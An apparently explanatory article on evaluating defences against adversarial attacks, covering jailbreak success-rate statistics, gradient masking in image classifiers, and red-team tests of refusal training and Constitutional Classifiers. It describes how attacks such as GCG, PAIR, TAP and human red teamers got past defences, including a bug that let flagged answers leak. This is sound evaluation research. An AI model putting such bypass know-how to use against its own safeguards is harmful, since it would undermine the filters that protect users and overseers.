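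Suppose one harmful request in a thousand is impossible to jailbreak. A random suite of 400 would contain no such request 67% of the time. If the hardest request in the suite had p = 0.1%, 10,000 attempts on each request would almost certainly jailbreak every one, and the tester would wrongly conclude that all harmful requests can be jailbroken. AdvBench probably reaches its limit sooner than its size suggests, because many of its requests are near-duplicates.

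Biroli's absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. Human auditors found that only 14% of the smaller model's answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a second, stricter judge. The predictions were about as accurate with the stricter judge's labels, although up to 43 of the 400 requests then never drew an answer labelled harmful in 10,000 variations. Both statistical models assume that attempts are independent, so neither applies to attacks that use earlier failures to choose the next attempt.

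### Random restarts on image classifiers

Many attacks on image classifiers start with a random change to the picture, within a permitted limit, and adjust it in small steps to make the classifier get the picture wrong. This search can get stuck, so testers often restart it from several random points. They count a picture as a failure if any run fools the classifier, so robust accuracy after r restarts is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right in every run.

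Suppose each of ten attack runs alone leaves robust accuracy at 50%. Combined robust accuracy counts only the pictures the model classifies correctly in all ten runs. If the model misclassifies the same pictures in every run, combined robust accuracy is still 50%. If each picture instead has an independent 50% chance of being misclassified in each run, combined robust accuracy drops to about 0.1%. Averaging the ten runs would give 50% in both cases.

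The any-success figure is the right one here because an ordinary classifier always gives the same label to the same picture. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can restart the search in private and use only the altered picture that works. (A language model may refuse a request it answered a moment ago, so its ASR@k also depends on randomness in its answers.) If robust accuracy is still falling as the tester adds restarts, the search is incomplete, so the reported figure is too high. A figure that has levelled off may also be too high, because all the restarts use the same search method and can fail for the same reason.

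### Choosing an attack by its score

Reporting only the highest ASR from several attacks biases the result, just as reporting only the best seed does. If ten attacks each have a true ASR of 20% and a team tests each on 100 goals, the highest measured ASR will average about 26%, assuming independent errors. On fresh goals, the chosen attack would still average 20%. Testing all ten on the same goals makes their errors partly cancel in the comparison, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

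An attack can score well by chance because of which answers were sampled or which requests were tested. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, guard against chance in the answers. For each of 100 harmful requests, they choose the strongest of nine attacks using one set of sampled answers and score it on another. Both sets cover the same requests, so, as they acknowledge, the score does not show how well the choice would carry over to new ones. A team that wants to make a claim about new requests also has to hold some requests back when choosing the attack.

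The team should also choose the attack by its strength against the system it will test. Zhou and Wang studied an experimental defence that steers a model away from opening words that tend to lead to harmful answers. On Gemma 3 with the defence active, attacks chosen for their strength against the undefended model had an estimated 57% chance of producing a harmful answer, compared with 87% for attacks chosen for their strength against the defended model. Both figures come from answers that were not used to choose the attacks.

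The tester doesn't need to pick the best of the ten attacks if they fix all ten in advance and count a goal as lost when any of them succeeds. This gives an any-success figure for the whole set, with a budget equal to the total number of attempts by all ten attacks.

### Which figure to report

The average is the right figure when each attempt can do separate harm. If an attacker sends the same prompt injection once to each of 1,000 comparable users, the expected number of victims is 1,000 × ASR@1. The any-success figure is right when one attacker can keep trying, can recognise a success and needs only one. The test should then allow as many attempts as the attacker could make before the service blocks the account. Since testers rarely know that number, they should publish ASR for a range of attempt limits.

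Counting a test as a success if the attack works with any seed makes sense when the seeds change the attack or the target's answer, because an attacker can try again with new ones. It doesn't make sense for training seeds, because an attacker faces the one defence that the developer deployed and can't pick the weakest of five retrained versions. To assess a training method, a tester should calculate ASR@k for each trained defence and then average the results.

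The filter team saw no successful attacks, so its average and any-success figures are both 0%. But if each attempt at any goal had a 1% chance of success, sixty independent attempts would all fail 55% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at each goal would succeed on about 63% of the goals.

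## Testing a defence on attacks from its own generator

If all the test attacks came from the generator that supplied the tuning attacks, an ASR of 0% would only describe how the filter performs against that generator. This would be true even if the filter team fixed every problem described so far by running thousands of cases, choosing varied requests, balancing its seeds and allowing many attempts per goal.

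### Degrees of relatedness

Test attacks can resemble training attacks more or less closely. This table runs from the closest relation to the most distant:

| Relation to the tuning attacks | Example for the filter |
|---|---|
| Same inputs | The messages the team used for tuning |
| New samples from the same generator | A new batch of rewritten requests |
| Same method, other settings | The same language model with different instructions |
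| Different method | Messages written by human testers |
| Attack adapted to the defence | A program that keeps changing a message until the filter lets it through |

Changing the seed or randomly splitting one collection of attacks into a tuning set and a test set gives new test samples from the same generator. Both methods stop a filter from passing by memorising its tuning messages, but the test still contains only attacks that the generator would make.

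Even changing the attack's settings can affect measured robustness. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that image classifiers trained on perturbations of one fixed size became robust only to perturbations of that size. Kurakin and colleagues therefore varied the size at random during training.

Whether an attack adapts to the defence is partly separate from which method it uses. Most attacks on image classifiers calculate their changes from the classifier under test, so rerunning the training attack on the finished classifier is both a same-source test and, in a weak sense, an adaptive one. Carlini and colleagues want testers to go further, by working out why a defence might stop existing attacks and then designing an attack that avoids the obstacle. Adapting to the defence can make a large difference, as Zhou and Wang found when they chose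 attacks for their strength against the defended language model instead of the undefended one.

Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk developed a defence that cleans attacked pictures of digits before they reach a classifier. In one experiment, they trained a separate version for each of nine attacks, then tested it on new pictures altered by the same attack. Accuracy was above 90% for seven of the nine. The attacks targeted the classifier without its defence, so these scores do not measure how well the defence would work against an attacker who took it into account. Carlini and colleagues say that resisting attackers who are unaware of a defence is the bare minimum.

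### The held-out argument

Developers sometimes argue that a defence generalises because they held the test attacks out of training. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The test attacks played no part in building the defence.
2. The test attacks and the training attacks are random samples from the same generator.
3. Therefore, the ASR on the test attacks estimates the ASR on all attacks from that generator.
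4. The attacks that the defence will face in use resemble the generator's attacks.
5. Therefore, the ASR on the test attacks estimates the ASR in use.

The reasoning up to the third step is sound, and it also justifies held-out test sets elsewhere in machine learning. The argument fails at the claim that real attacks resemble the generator's, a claim developers often leave unstated. Holding out samples provides no evidence for this claim, because the claim is about what attackers will do.

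Suppose the filter team's generator puts every request into the same role-play template. Three quite different filters could come out of the tuning:

| What the filter blocks | ASR on tuning attacks | ASR on new attacks from the generator | ASR on the same requests without the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the tuning messages | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Any message that uses the template | 0% | 0% | 100% |
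| Harmful requests in any wording | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The held-out test identifies the filter that memorised its tuning messages, but it gives a perfect score to both the filter that recognises the template and the filter that recognises harmful requests. A single harmful request without the template would distinguish these two, but the generator puts the template in every attack, so testing on more of its attacks would not help.

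A mathematical guarantee for unseen attacks also needs an assumption about them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) derives one for image classifiers trained on attacks from several fixed sources. If the classifier withstands those attacks, the guarantee bounds its error on a future attack, as long as the attacker does not choose one that is much stronger on average than those in training.

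### How much a same-source test leaves open

A simple formula shows how much the missing claim matters. Let Q be the mix of attacks that the defence will face in use, and let w be the share of those attacks that are unlike anything the generator makes. Then

R_Q = (1 − w)R_in + wR_out

Here R_Q is the ASR over all real attacks, R_in is the ASR on those that resemble the generator's, and R_out is the ASR on the rest. A same-source test estimates R_in, as long as real attacks of that kind come in roughly the same proportions as the generator's, but it doesn't measure R_out.

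Suppose R_in is 0% and w is 0.4. Then R_Q is 0.4 × R_out, which may lie anywhere from 0% to 40%. The filter that recognises harmful requests is at the bottom of this range and the one that recognises the template is at the top. Running more same-source cases barely helps:

| Same-source cases, all without a success | 95% upper limit on R_in | Highest R_Q consistent with that limit |
|---|---|---|
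| 60 | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 40.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 40.0% |

A few outside attacks would help far more. If the team added 20 independent random draws from the real attacks that its generator could not have made, and all of them failed, the upper limit on R_Q would fall from 42.9% to about 10%. (This calculation uses 97.5% limits for R_in and R_out separately, so that both hold together with at least 95% confidence.)

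Such a sample is hard to draw, since Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks. The team doesn't know w either, and w can change. Attackers who find that role-play no longer works will try something else, which pushes w towards 1 and R_Q towards R_out. A defence that stops only one kind of attack may therefore work for a while after release, then fail as attackers change their methods.

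### Learning the pattern or disabling the search

The template filter passes its test because it has learned a regularity in the generator's output. A defence can also pass by making the generator produce weak attacks.

Most of them use the gradient, which indicates for each pixel whether a small increase in its value would raise or lower the classifier's loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that should raise the loss:

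x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

A single-step attack works well if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient at the original picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and trimming any change that exceeds ε.

Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves these attacks without a useful gradient to follow. For example, training may make the loss curve so sharply around each picture that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction. The attack then fails to find a damaging change, although some still exist within the permitted limit. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker may still find them by using a different loss function or querying the classifier and observing its outputs.

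Trying the attacked pictures on other classifiers can help distinguish the two mechanisms. The pictures may still fool other classifiers if the original classifier has learned a pattern in the attacks, but they are likely to be weak against other classifiers too if it has disabled the search. The filter team needs to worry mainly about learned patterns, because its generator rewrites requests without feedback from the filter. If the generator used the filter's scores to guide its rewriting, a disabled search could also be a problem.

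A same-source score can be too high to reflect real robustness. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) discusses an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.7, for pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly. The reported accuracy was therefore possible only because FGSM failed to find the available attacks.

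### A classifier that did better under attack

Kurakin and colleagues gave one of the first clear examples of a misleading same-source test. They trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and replaced half of the pictures in each training batch with attacked versions. They then tested it on 50,000 separate photographs:

| Attack used for both training and testing | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
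|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% to 88.7% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.0% to 73.4% |

The ranges cover four attack sizes, from 2 to 16 steps on the 256-step pixel scale. The classifier trained on FGSM was about 10 points more accurate on attacked photographs than on untouched ones.

FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its changes, and Kurakin and colleagues believe the classifier learned to infer the label from those changes. They call this label leaking. The photographs were new, but the changes contained the same kind of clue as those in training. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that did not rely on the correct label or that took many steps.

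*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct label. It suggests that training on one-step attacks can change the gradients so that a step meant to raise the loss lowers it. This explanation attributes the high score more to a failure of the attack than to the model learning a clue to the label. The two papers disagree about the cause, but under either explanation the high score does not reflect robustness.

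Label leaking can easily go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues went back to an older classifier of handwritten digits and found that it leaked 79 labels on a test set of 10,000 pictures. For most attack sizes, the attack caused so many other errors that accuracy was still lower on attacked pictures than on clean ones, as a tester would expect.

Avoiding label leaking did not make the defence robust to stronger attacks. A classifier trained on one-step attacks towards the least likely label was about 74% accurate under that attack. When the attack took many small steps towards the same label, accuracy was 29.1% at the smallest attack size and 1.5% at the largest. An undefended classifier scored 23.3% and 0.7%, so the training added very little protection. Under another multi-step attack, the trained classifier did slightly worse than the undefended one at every attack size.

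Training on steps towards the least likely label also protected the classifier against the other one-step attacks in the study, which were not used in its training. But training on a version of FGSM that used the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one gave only 40% to 43% accuracy under ordinary FGSM, compared with 37% to 41% without adversarial training. It is therefore hard to predict from the similarity of two attacks whether training on one will protect against the other.

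### Training that weakened the attack

Kurakin and colleagues also found that multi-step attacks made on one classifier often failed on another. They concluded that their defence gave indirect protection against attackers who had no access to the classifier and had to develop attacks elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, tested this on the same defended classifier and found it more vulnerable than expected. The table gives the share of pictures that each classifier mislabelled at an attack size of 16:

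| Attack | Undefended classifier | Classifier trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| The one-step attack from training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst result from attacks developed on other classifiers | 51.2% | 40.8% |
| The training attack with two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

In the same-source test, the attack raised the trained classifier's error rate by less than 5 percentage points. Attacks developed on other classifiers, without access to the target, raised it by nearly 19 points.

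The attack with a random step uses half of the permitted change for a random movement before it calculates the gradient. The random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, and the attack also did better than one that calculated the gradient twice. For this classifier, the gradient at the original picture was therefore a worse guide than a random direction. The training had stopped the gradient search from working there, but it worked again when started a short distance away.

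Other measurements also suggest that training made the one-step attack weaker. On 1,000 pictures, the attack produced on average about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could produce on the undefended classifier, but only 7% on the trained one. Attacks calculated on the trained classifier were also weaker against other classifiers. They fooled a standard classifier on 36.4% of pictures, compared with 42% to 44% for attacks calculated on two other undefended classifiers. This difference would be harder to explain if the trained classifier had only learned to recognise the attack.

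Tramèr and colleagues explain why training can end this way. The training procedure rewards a classifier for low loss on the attacked pictures it sees. A classifier can achieve this either by resisting all permitted changes or by making the attack produce poor changes, so the procedure does not favour real robustness.

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds attacks calculated on other classifiers, whose own training is already finished. The classifier in training cannot weaken those attacks, because they don't depend on its gradient. To test it, the researchers used attacks from three further classifiers that had played no part in training:

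| Sources of the training attacks | Error on its own one-step attack | Worst error on attacks from the further classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Itself and two other classifiers | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Itself and three other classifiers | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The classifier that did best against its own one-step attack did worst against the outside attacks, so a developer choosing among the three by same-source scores would have picked the most vulnerable one. The other two were practically tied on outside attacks. Even with the remedy, attackers with full access could defeat the new classifiers about as often as before, using either the random-step attack or multi-step attacks.

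A public competition in 2017 showed that an average over attacks can also hide weaknesses. The winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy across all the submitted attacks, but scored only 11.8% on some of them. Another entry, which randomly altered pictures before passing them to the classifier from ensemble adversarial training, scored at least 53.6% on every attack.

### Defences without a usable gradient

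Some defences remove the gradient by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all presented as robust to attackers with full access. Seven made the gradient hard to calculate or unhelpful. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's own paper had set for the attacker.

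One of the seven, thermometer encoding, was also a case of same-source testing. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoded value changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient attacks have no usable gradient. The defence's developers therefore built their own attack and used it both to train the classifier and to test it.

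The developers reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues obtained the same figure using the developers' attack. Athalye's team then built another attack that replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47% at the same attack size, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust, even though it had appeared to make it much more robust under the developers' attack.

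The original test contained a warning. Attacks developed on a different classifier had already reduced accuracy to 67%, 13 points below the result for the developers' attack, which had full access. An attacker with full access can always reuse attacks developed elsewhere, so full access should never give a weaker result. Athalye and colleagues list this and four other signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

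- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the classifier succeed more often than attacks with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds damaging changes where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the permitted size of the changes does not raise the success rate.

A developer can check for some of these signs with its own attack. For instance, it can remove the size limit without needing a new method, and any success rate below 100% would show that the attack is not working properly. These checks can reveal masking, but passing them does not rule it out, because the researchers acknowledge that the signs may not cover every case.

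Several of the other defences had failed for related reasons. One dropped parts of the network at random, and its developers had tested it only with one-step attacks that calculated the gradient from a single random draw. A multi-step attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its developers had attacked a small fixed set of these patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that broader attack and reduced accuracy to 0%.

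### Robustness that collapsed during training

One-step training became popular again a few years later because it is much faster than training on multi-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training could work if each attack began from a random point within the permitted limit. They also described how it fails. They tested each classifier on CIFAR-10 with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starting points:

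| Attack used in training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, with steps twice as large | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In the failed runs, a reasonably robust classifier lost all of its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the training data, while its results against FGSM still looked excellent. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting.

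Robust accuracy under PGD fell to 0% even on the training pictures, so the problem was not memorisation of those pictures, as the name could suggest. Testing on new pictures with the old attack would have missed the collapse, but a different attack would have revealed it even on the old pictures. Wong and colleagues detect it by running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training pictures. Stopping the failed FGSM run when this check detected a collapse preserved a robust accuracy of 38.86%.

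They suggest that the attacks were too uniform. When FGSM starts from the original picture, it moves each pixel by the full amount or not at all, so the classifier may learn to resist only those changes. The changes that PGD found against collapsed classifiers tended to move pixels by amounts in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different explanation, which is that a random start makes the total change smaller on average, and the gradient predicts the effect of smaller changes more accurately.

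A random start does not fully solve the problem. At twice the attack size, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found a robust accuracy of 22.24% with random-start FGSM and 30.65% with ten-step PGD. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that random starts delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th, so a single test at the 60th pass would have missed it.

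Whether training fails can also depend on the seed. Wong and colleagues trained digit classifiers with an earlier form of random-start FGSM, using ten seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, compared with 86.21% and 0.75 points for their own version. A single run of the earlier method could therefore have made it look much better or much worse than its average.

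### When same-source training held up

These failures don't mean that training on attacks can't work. Mądry and colleagues also trained image classifiers on attacks that they calculated during training, but they used PGD from random starting points. They then tested the classifiers on the training attack and on others:

| Test | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
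| The PGD attack from training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest attack in the test | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Robust accuracy fell by about 4 points between the training attack and the strongest attack, far less than in the one-step experiments. The strongest attacks were forms of PGD with more steps and, for the digits, 20 random restarts. On their own, these results mainly show that the defence withstood stronger settings of the same method. Accuracy fell no further in tests with a different loss function or with attacks developed on other classifiers.

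Outside researchers provided better evidence. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, including this one, and could not reduce its robustness below the claimed level. It was one of only two that did not rely on obscuring the gradient. Wong and colleagues reported in 2020 that the approach had still not been broken. Researchers have since built standard suites, such as AutoAttack, to test image defences with attacks that the defences' developers did not choose.

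Mądry and colleagues attribute the success to PGD's thorough search. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. If almost every search ends at about the same loss, other gradient attacks probably won't find a much higher one, and a classifier trained to resist PGD should resist them too. The researchers present this as a conjecture and accept that isolated, much more damaging changes may exist.

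This argument supplies the missing step in the held-out argument, at least for gradient attacks within a fixed limit. The generator's attacks are close to the strongest of that kind, so R_out should not be much higher than R_in. The same reasoning does not apply to a generator that merely produces plausible attacks, such as one that rewrites requests in a familiar style, because other attacks may be stronger.

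The protection also has limits. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply once the changes became slightly larger than those in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training against changes capped per pixel gives only limited robustness to changes whose size is measured in another way. Carlini and colleagues would not count such attacks as breaking the defence, because its developers never claimed to stop them, but someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier would still want to know about them.

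### Uses of a same-source test

A same-source test is a valid check that training did what the developer intended. If a defence fails on new attacks from its own generator, there is little need to test it on anything else. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk's defence failed in this way on two of their nine attacks, which both covered the pictures in heavy random noise. Accuracy was only 18.9% and 11.4%, even though they had trained a separate version of the defence for each.

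The test can also catch regressions. If the filter team updates its filter and the ASR on the old generator's attacks rises from 0% to 10%, the update has damaged something that used to work. A fixed generator makes the two versions easier to compare because the attacks stay the same.

It may even be the right final test for some narrow claims. If many attackers use one public tool unmodified, a company may want to know whether its filter stops that tool. New samples from the tool then represent the attacks of interest, and w is close to 0. The result stops being informative once attackers modify the tool or switch to another one.

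## Same-source and outside attacks on language-model defences

Defences for language models can fail in the same way as the image classifiers trained on one-step attacks. But when a defence does worse against outside attacks than against attacks from its own generator, unfamiliarity is only one possible reason. The outside attacks may be stronger or be allowed more attempts. Their goals may also be easier to achieve against any model, or the judge may be quicker to count an attack as successful.

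Running the same attacks on the undefended system helps to tell these explanations apart. For each attack, a tester can calculate

share of successes removed = 1 − (ASR with the defence ÷ ASR without it)

If two attacks each have an ASR of 60% against an undefended model, and a defence cuts one attack's ASR to 6% and the other's to 48%, the defence removes 90% of the first attack's successes and 20% of the second's. The attacks were equally strong against the undefended model, so a difference in general strength can't explain the gap.

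### Training against a single attack

An unusually complete comparison of this kind dates from 2024 and uses models that are now old. *HarmBench* introduced a training method called R2D2 together with its test suite. R2D2 trains a model to resist GCG, the attack that searches for a string to add to a request. GCG looks for an input x that makes the model likely to give a chosen target text t, such as the start of a helpful answer. R2D2 works against this with two losses:

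away loss = −log(1 − f(t | x))

toward loss = −log f(r | x)

Here f(t | x) is the probability that the model answers x with t, and r is a fixed refusal. The first loss shrinks as the target text becomes less likely, and the second shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one attack input, so the researchers kept a pool of 180 inputs instead of starting a new search at every training step. At each of 500 steps, they took eight inputs from the pool, improved them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trained the model on the results. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

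They applied this training to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a version of the same base model whose developers had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. Both models faced 16 attacks on the same 400 requests, with the same judges. The table shows seven of the attacks:

| Attack | ASR on Zephyr | ASR on R2D2 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, the training attack | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
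| GCG strings made on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such templates | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP, which explores several rewritings | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |
| TAP prompts made on another model | 69.3% | 54.3% | 22% |

The training removed nearly all of GCG's successes but few of PAIR's or TAP's. The 5.7-point drop in TAP's success rate could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 in an unpaired test).

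The full set of attacks can be used to check whether the outside attacks were simply stronger. Seven of the 16, including GCG, use a model's gradients to search for strings of tokens. These seven had an average ASR of 63% on Zephyr, compared with about 62% for the other nine. On R2D2, the seven averaged 3% and the other nine averaged 31%. The two groups were about equally strong before the training and had the same goals and judges, so the best explanation for the difference is that the other nine attacks were unlike those it used.

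Adaptation to the trained model doesn't explain it either. The TAP prompts in the last row came from attacks on a different model, and they still succeeded on over half of the requests. AutoDAN did adapt to the trained model but lost most of its successes. A more plausible explanation is that R2D2 learned to refuse openly harmful requests whatever the attacker adds to them. GCG and the human-written templates keep the original request word for word, while PAIR and TAP change it.

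This would also explain why the training transferred to the human-written templates. On the suite's standard requests, which come without additional context, the ASR with no jailbreak fell from 83% to 1%. Zephyr had no training in refusal, so any refusal training, with or without GCG, would probably have produced some of that improvement.

Which model looks safer depends on the attack. The developers of Llama 2 7B Chat had trained it on several rounds of attacks written by people. Its ASR under GCG was 32.5%, so R2D2 looks much more robust in a same-source test. Under PAIR, however, Llama 2's ASR was 9.3%, compared with 48.0% for R2D2.

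An attack's measured success rate also depends on which requests are tested. GCG succeeded against R2D2 on none of the standard requests but on 21% of those that came with a supporting document or other context. A developer running its own attack on standard requests and an outside tester running the same attack on contextual ones would therefore have measured success rates 21 percentage points apart.

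### Training on varied attacks

*HarmBench* suggests that training may need several different attacks to give general robustness. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) tries to get that variety from one generator. It fills a grid of 100 cells with prompts, and each cell combines one of ten kinds of harm with one of ten styles of attack. A language model repeatedly alters an existing prompt to suit another cell, and a second model compares the target's responses to the new prompt and to the cell's current one. The prompt that draws the more unsafe response stays in the cell.

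The researchers filled 15 such grids with attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used the 1,200 prompts from 12 grids to fine-tune the model to refuse, and held out the other 300. They then ran three tests:

| Test | ASR before tuning | ASR after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 held-out prompts | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR on JailbreakBench requests | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming run against the tuned model | 92% | 39% |

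The first and third tests use the same generator but give very different results. The held-out prompts were selected because they worked on the old model, whereas the new run kept prompts that worked on the tuned one. The new run also made more attempts, about 20 per cell over 2,000 rounds. If each attempt independently had the 0.3% chance of success measured on the held-out prompts, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed in only about 6% of cells. That 0.3% comes from one success in 300 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.8%, which would give about 31%. Repetition may therefore account for part of the rise to 39%, but the search probably also found weaknesses that the held-out prompts did not cover.

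PAIR is the outside attack here, but its 0% success rate after tuning is limited evidence of robustness, because PAIR was already weak against this model before tuning, at 14%. That 14% appears to come from a version of PAIR that used the same attacker model as Rainbow Teaming, so the two generators were related. In that version, 14 prompts succeeded on 11 of the 100 requests, which would make the ASR 11% as a share of requests. Zero successes on 100 requests gives an upper limit of 3.0% on the ASR after tuning, so the tuning did help against PAIR, but a stronger outside attack might have succeeded much more often.

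Other results from Samvelyan and colleagues show that an outside collection of attacks can be weak. Prompts that their method found by attacking Mistral 7B succeeded 96% of the time on that model but only 1% of the time on the untuned Llama 2 7B Chat. A developer who tested Llama 2 with those prompts would have measured an ASR close to zero using an independent attack, even though a search aimed at Llama 2 itself reached over 90%.

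PAIR and Rainbow Teaming both produce fluent requests, which may help explain why training transferred more easily between them than from GCG to PAIR. But the two experiments used different models. Llama 2 already resisted PAIR fairly well and Zephyr did not, so the difference in transfer can't be attributed to the training attacks alone.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, compared generators that are more closely related. Each trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for prompts that lead the target to give toxic answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so the attacker tends to settle on a few similar prompts, a problem known as mode collapse. Lee and colleagues instead train the attacker to produce each prompt x with a probability proportional to its reward:

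P(x) ∝ R₁(x) × R₂(x)

R₁ is high when a classifier finds the target's answers toxic, and R₂ is high when the prompt resembles natural text. If only two prompts existed, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, an attacker that maximised reward would end up using the first almost every time, while one that followed the proportional rule would use it 53% of the time. The researchers then collect the successful prompts and train a fresh copy of the attacker on them, weighting each prompt equally.

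Lee and colleagues report that models tuned to refuse these prompts were robust to attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods, and more robust than models tuned on those methods' own prompts. Variety may explain this transfer, since a generator that covers many kinds of attack is likely to produce those that a narrower generator produces, while the reverse is less likely. The result is much weaker evidence of robustness to attacks such as GCG or PAIR, because the attackers in this comparison were all language models trained to provoke toxic answers.

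The method does not guarantee varied attacks. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, describe this family of attackers as notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, and find that the noisy rewards in red teaming make the collapse worse. Their version compares prompts in pairs to stabilise training, and adds a component that keeps the attacker from getting stuck on gibberish. A developer who relies on such a generator for variety should therefore measure how varied its attacks are.

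### Synthetic jailbreaks and human red teamers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published tests of filters against both automatic and human attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters. One checks the user's messages, and the other checks the model's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through.

Language models generated most of the training data. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model without safety training write requests and answers for each kind. They then varied these through translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asked it to invent new ones, including some that span several turns of a conversation.

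| | Automated test | Human test |
|---|---|---|
| Filters tested | Later version, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prototype, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Attacks | Held-out jailbreak attempts | Attempts by invited red teamers |
| Measure | Share of attempts refused | Questions answered in enough detail, out of ten |
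| Result | Over 95% refused, compared with 14% without the filters | No participant answered all ten |

For the human test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They define a universal jailbreak as a method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. They estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours looking for one, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

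No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. At a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's, no participant answered more than six. Participants therefore found no universal jailbreak, but they did extract some harmful information.

The two tests used different filters, goals, numbers of attempts and measures of success, so their results do not show that the filters withstood people as well as they withstood synthetic attacks. The people attacked a prototype that refused far more harmless messages than the later version, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Their results therefore do not show how well the later version would have withstood the same people.

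Requiring answers to all ten questions also makes success much rarer. A jailbreak with an independent 60% chance of working on each question would work on all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues defend the requirement on the grounds that the threat they have in mind is a non-expert who needs reliable help with every step of a long process. That is reasonable for weapons that are hard to make. For a single question whose answer is dangerous by itself, the number of questions that anyone managed to get answered would be more relevant.

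Human testers also found an error in the software around the filters. It let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and one report of it first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. A test that checked only whether the filter flagged an answer would have counted those attacks as blocked.

Anthropic continued to use outside attackers for the successor system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank red teamers supported by HackerOne, as well as two government bodies (the UK's AISI and the US CAISI) and the research organisation FAR.AI. Two members of the paper's own team also attacked the classifiers. AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI tested various versions, so readers need to know which version each result concerns. If the developer changed the filters after an attack failed, that failure is weak evidence about the later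 version.

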